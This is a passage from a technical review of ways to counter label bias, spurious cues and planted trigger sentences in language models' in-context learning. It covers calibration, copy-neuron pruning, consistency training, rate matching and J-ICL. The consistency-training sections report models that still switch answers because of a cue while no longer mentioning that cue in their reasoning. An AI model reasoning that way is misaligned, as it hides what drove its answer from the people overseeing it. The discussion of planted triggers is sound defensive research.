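| 175 billion, RTE (entailment) | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The gains are very large where label bias was ruining the results. The last two rows show little change, either because the model was already doing well or because something other than label bias was limiting it. On AG News, the method came close to the best correction of this form that the researchers could find using labelled data.

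The content-free input used for calibration may not be neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" on sentiment tasks made it lean towards the positive label. For tasks with sentence pairs, *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that the model may treat the question and answer as a match if both are "N/A". Calibration then corrects for a preference for "entailment" that real pairs don't produce.

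Domain-context calibration, by Fei and colleagues, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. It draws as many words as an average input has, repeats this 20 times and averages the label probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C), \qquad \hat{y} = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\; \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}(y \mid C)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is the query and $M$ is the number of random texts. Calibrating with random words from the task's own texts corrects for bias that comes from the task's vocabulary, which "N/A" can't measure. In the hate speech example, random words from the tweets gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for "neutral". If a real tweet gets 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", dividing by those baselines gives about 0.95 for "hate" and 2 for "neutral", so the calibrated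 answer is "neutral".

On three sets of tweets with a strong lean of this kind, the domain-based version, which uses random words, raised GPT-3's average score with eight demonstrations from 47.4 to 61.8, while contextual calibration raised it only to 49.8. With no demonstrations, the domain-based version raised the score from 51.5 to 61.4, but contextual calibration lowered it to 36.2. Random words don't solve the problem with sentence pairs, though. *Batch Calibration* reports that both methods fail on QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question.

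Domain-context calibration also needs a collection of unlabelled test texts, which someone with a single query doesn't have. In-context calibration, by Jang and colleagues, uses the demonstrations instead. It takes out one demonstration at a time and asks the model to label its text using the others. It then does this again with the words of the text shuffled. The average of all these predictions becomes the divisor:

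$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\lambda P_i + (1-\lambda)P_{R(i)}\big)$$

$P_i$ is the prediction for the text of demonstration $i$, $P_{R(i)}$ is the prediction for its shuffled version, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. If most of the texts relate to business, the model will tend to label them "business", and dividing by the average reduces that tendency when it labels the query.

These are GPT-J's average scores (F1) over 27 datasets, with the normal labels and with unrelated number strings as labels:

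| Method | Normal labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| In-context calibration | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Without the shuffled texts ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| With "N/A" in place of the shuffled texts | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Shuffling adds very little, so most of the benefit comes from having the model label the demonstrations. The higher score with unrelated labels is informative because the model has to learn what those labels mean from the prompt. But it doesn't prove that the model learned the mapping better, since removing a bias towards one number string would also raise the score.

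### What a constant correction can't reach

For a given prompt and set of reference texts, all three methods divide each label's probability by a number that is the same for every query. With two labels, this subtracts a constant from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by that of "negative". A planted sentence changes the log-odds only for queries that contain it.

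Suppose a favourable review contributes +2 to the log-odds and an unfavourable one −2. The prompt adds a general lean of +0.5, and the planted sentence adds −5. A positive total means that the model answers "positive":

| Review | Before calibration | After subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, no planted sentence | +2.5 | +2 |
| Unfavourable, no planted sentence | −1.5 | −2 |
| Favourable, with the sentence | −2.5 | −3 |
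| Unfavourable, with the sentence | −6.5 | −7 |

Calibration removes the lean completely, but the model still classifies the favourable review with the sentence as negative. Subtracting a different constant wouldn't help, because that review scores lower than the unfavourable one without the sentence, and subtracting the same number from both can't change their order. In this example, a single cut-off can classify all four reviews correctly only if the sentence's effect is smaller than 4, the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable review. Even then, a reference text without the sentence wouldn't be enough to work out where to put the cut-off.

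This can mislead anyone testing calibration on planted triggers. In Tang and colleagues' counter-test sets, every item contains the trigger, so its effect is the same on all of them. Adding 4.5 to the log-odds would raise the favourable review with the sentence to +2, and the cue's effect would seem to have disappeared. But the unfavourable review without the sentence would then score +3 and be classified as positive. A fair test needs reviews from both classes, with and without the trigger.

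Calibration works well against biases caused by label frequency, recency, common label words and subject matter that favours one label throughout. It can't remove shortcuts based on triggers, length or style when these vary between queries, or stop a model from applying a false theory of physics.

### Switching off neurons that copy

Changing the model can, in principle, alter how it responds to individual queries. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, tried to make models less likely to repeat answers from the prompt. They count an error as copying if the model's answer is wrong and also appears in the demonstrations. In their main example, the task is to count vowels:

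```
New York → 2
Lyon → 1
Florida →
```

The right answer is 3, so answering 1 or 2 would be a copying error. They looked for neurons that contribute to such errors using integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron $w_j$ from zero to its normal value $\hat{w}_j$ and adds up its effect along the way:

$$\text{score}_j = \hat{w}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,|\Delta|}{\partial w_j}\bigg|_{w_j = \alpha \hat{w}_j} d\alpha$$

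$\Delta$ is the probability of the correct answer minus the total probability of the answers in the prompt. They averaged the scores over many vowel-counting prompts and set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, choosing the layer and a share of 1% to 10% of its neurons on separate vowel-counting data. Then they tested the same pruned model on other tasks. This table shows accuracy in per cent with one demonstration:

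| Model and task | Not pruned | Copying neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million, antonyms | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| OPT, 350 million, capital letters | 24 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-2 small, antonyms | 6 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-2 small, capital letters | 24 | 53 | 34 |
| BLOOM, 560 million, antonyms | 57 | 61 | 57 |
| BLOOM, 560 million, capital letters | 76 | 81 | 76 |

Impressively, neurons identified with a vowel-counting task also matter for antonyms. Pruning random neurons usually had no effect, although it accounted for about a third of GPT-2's gain on the capital-letters task. The gains from pruning the identified neurons were mostly smaller with more demonstrations. Pruning them also generally helped Mamba, a family of state-space models, so the tendency to copy isn't unique to transformers.

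However, the definition of a copying error is too broad for some tasks. In sentiment classification, both labels normally appear in the prompt, so every wrong label counts as copied, whatever caused the mistake. Ali and colleagues report that pruning also improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on SST-2, but this can't show that the models copied less. They didn't test planted triggers, and a neuron that promotes recent answers may play no part in linking a stray sentence to a label.

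### Training on examples with a misleading feature

One could also train a model to handle misleading features in its examples. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a transformer to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background (water or land) usually matched the bird. The transformer had 80 million weights, and they trained it from scratch on sequences of up to 512 labelled pictures, each represented as a list of numbers.

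The ordinary method failed in two ways. Because every sequence had the same task, the model memorised the task and ignored the examples. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two. The model also did considerably better when the background matched the bird.

The researchers made two main changes:

- They shuffled the positions of the numbers in the picture representations, with a new shuffle for each sequence. The model could no longer memorise which numbers indicate a waterbird, so it had to work this out from the examples.
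- They added a practice query after every example. In the examples, the background matched the bird 90% of the time, but in the queries it matched only half the time. A model that followed the background would therefore get half the queries wrong and learn not to rely on it. Later parts of the sequence couldn't attend to these queries, so they didn't serve as extra examples.

With both changes, the model matched and sometimes outperformed standard methods for resisting misleading features. The second change had a large effect when the researchers made the background easier to detect in the image representations.

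The model's resistance to misleading features didn't carry over to new tasks. Training on many different artificial tasks solved this problem for new tasks generated in a similar way, but the model was still easily misled when the data came from a different source and the misleading feature was strong.

This setup differs greatly from a prompt that gives a language model four reviews. The researchers had to know the background of each training picture to balance the queries. A full sequence also had around 50 pictures in which the background did not match the bird, so the examples contained evidence against the shortcut. When a cue matches the label in every demonstration, the prompt contains no such evidence.

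### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training starts from a model that can already do the task. Chua and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 in three steps:

1. Ask a question without any cue and save the model's reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

This doesn't require correct answers, because the model learns from its own responses. The cue in training was always a user suggesting an answer, worded in many different ways. The researchers then tested other cues and datasets. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model gave the wrong answer favoured by the cue when the cue was present than when it was absent. The control model had extra training on its own responses to prompts without cues.

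| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Test question shown earlier with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet (Hindsight Neglect) | 34 | 33 | 25 |

The result for black squares is surprisingly good, since learning a symbol's meaning from examples seems very different from agreeing with a user. But the control model also showed more than half of the 31-point improvement, so consistency training itself accounts for only about 13 points. On Hindsight Neglect, the control model hardly improved, and consistency training did 8 points better.

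The method needs a version of the prompt without the cue. Researchers can easily remove a black square, but they can't remove the order of the answer options, because options always have some order. When GPT-3.5 had to choose the better of two responses, swapping them changed its choice 51% of the time before training and 49% afterwards. The training also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question.

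Accuracy without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, though the control model's accuracy fell by about as much. On tasks that require repeating a user's mistake exactly, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so a model that learns to ignore suggestions may also ignore some it should follow.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

The saved response in consistency training comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. Training a model to reproduce that response therefore discourages the model from following the cue and from writing about it.

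Imran and colleagues applied consistency training to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and GPT OSS, an open reasoning model with 20 billion, using a persuasive argument for a wrong answer as the cue. They tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, with cues that included black squares and wrongly labelled demonstrations. Among answers that still switched to the cued option, the training substantially reduced how often the responses mentioned the cue, but for GPT OSS it didn't significantly reduce the average rate of switching on cues that weren't in the training data.

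If the model mentions the cue less often, silent switches can become more common even when it also follows the cue less often. For example, if the following rate falls from 15% to 12% and the mention rate falls from 40% to 10%, silent switches rise from 9% to 10.8% of questions.

Imran and colleagues propose rate matching to avoid this. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. Let $p_x$ be the share of answers with the cue that choose the cued option, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue then gets a reward of

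$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response chose the cued option and 0 if it didn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. Only the final answer affects the reward, so the model is free to write about the cue in its reasoning.

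Rate matching reduced Llama's switching on cues that weren't in training about as much as consistency training did, and it reduced GPT OSS's switching more. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of these cues, and GPT OSS mentioned the black squares more often than before. On the cue used in training, rate matching reduced switching less than consistency training did. GPT OSS also mentioned that cue less often than before, so rewarding only the answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

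The two methods also differ in how much data they involve. Consistency training needed at least 2,000 training questions to have a significant effect. Rate matching used only 64 questions, but with 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 responses.

The test questions were so hard that the untrained models got only 13% and 11% right without a cue. Models that are mostly guessing will sometimes switch answers by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these switches from those caused by the cue. They also counted mentions of the cue generously, including indirect references that a reader who didn't know about the cue might miss.

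In principle, rate matching doesn't need a cue-free prompt. For example, it could train a model to choose each answer position equally often. But all the experiments used a cue-free prompt for comparison, so this advantage is untested.

### Learning when the examples apply

Some training methods aim to make models better at using demonstrations. *MetaICL* (2021) trains a model on a large collection of tasks in few-shot form. It draws $k+1$ examples of a task, presents $k$ of them as demonstrations and uses the last as the query. Symbol tuning goes further by using arbitrary symbols as labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) applied this method to four versions of Flan-PaLM, using 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. On some datasets, it restored the models' ability to follow flipped labels, which they had lost in instruction tuning.

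This helps a model that pays too little attention to its demonstrations, but it can make matters worse for one that follows them too readily. Li and colleagues compared both methods with their own, Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), which trains on two kinds of prompt. In the first, the rule in the demonstrations applies to the query, and the model has to use it. In the second, the wording indicates that the rule is somebody's private theory or isn't in force, and the model has to answer by the real rule. Many of the prompts come in matched pairs with the same query and the same correct answer. The model trains only on the final answer and never sees a label saying whether the rule applies.

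The table shows each model's Reality Rate on FakeContext-Bench, in per cent (a higher rate means that it chose the real rule over the false one more often):

| Model | Base | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.66 | 22.89 | 26.40 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.51 | 24.26 | 9.77 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 24.12 | 22.32 | 8.30 | 36.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.50 | 4.28 | 20.25 | 43.33 |

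MetaICL lowered the rate of answers based on the real rule for all four models, nearly to zero for Llama. Symbol tuning had a similar effect on the two larger Qwen models. J-ICL raised the rate for three of the four models and gave each model its best score on ICLEval, the general test of in-context learning. So a model can get better at learning from examples without becoming more likely to follow a false rule. But even the highest rate was only 43.33%, so these models still chose the false rule more often than the real one.

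The prompts with inapplicable rules were essential. When Li and colleagues left them out for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, its Reality Rate fell to 17.25%, well below its starting value.

To test whether a model trained this way simply learns to distrust any rule described as private, the researchers wrote prompts that called the rule either "private" or "official" but explicitly said it applied to the query. The model gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, which is good evidence that it doesn't. Exact wording may still matter somewhat, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 6.44 points with the original statements but only 3.21 points when the researchers reworded them using few of the same words.

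J-ICL probably wouldn't help much with a planted trigger, though nobody seems to have tried it. Its training prompts contain wording that indicates whether the demonstrated rule applies. Film reviews in which the negative ones end with "This is a shortcut." contain no such wording, apart from the accidental hint in the trigger itself.
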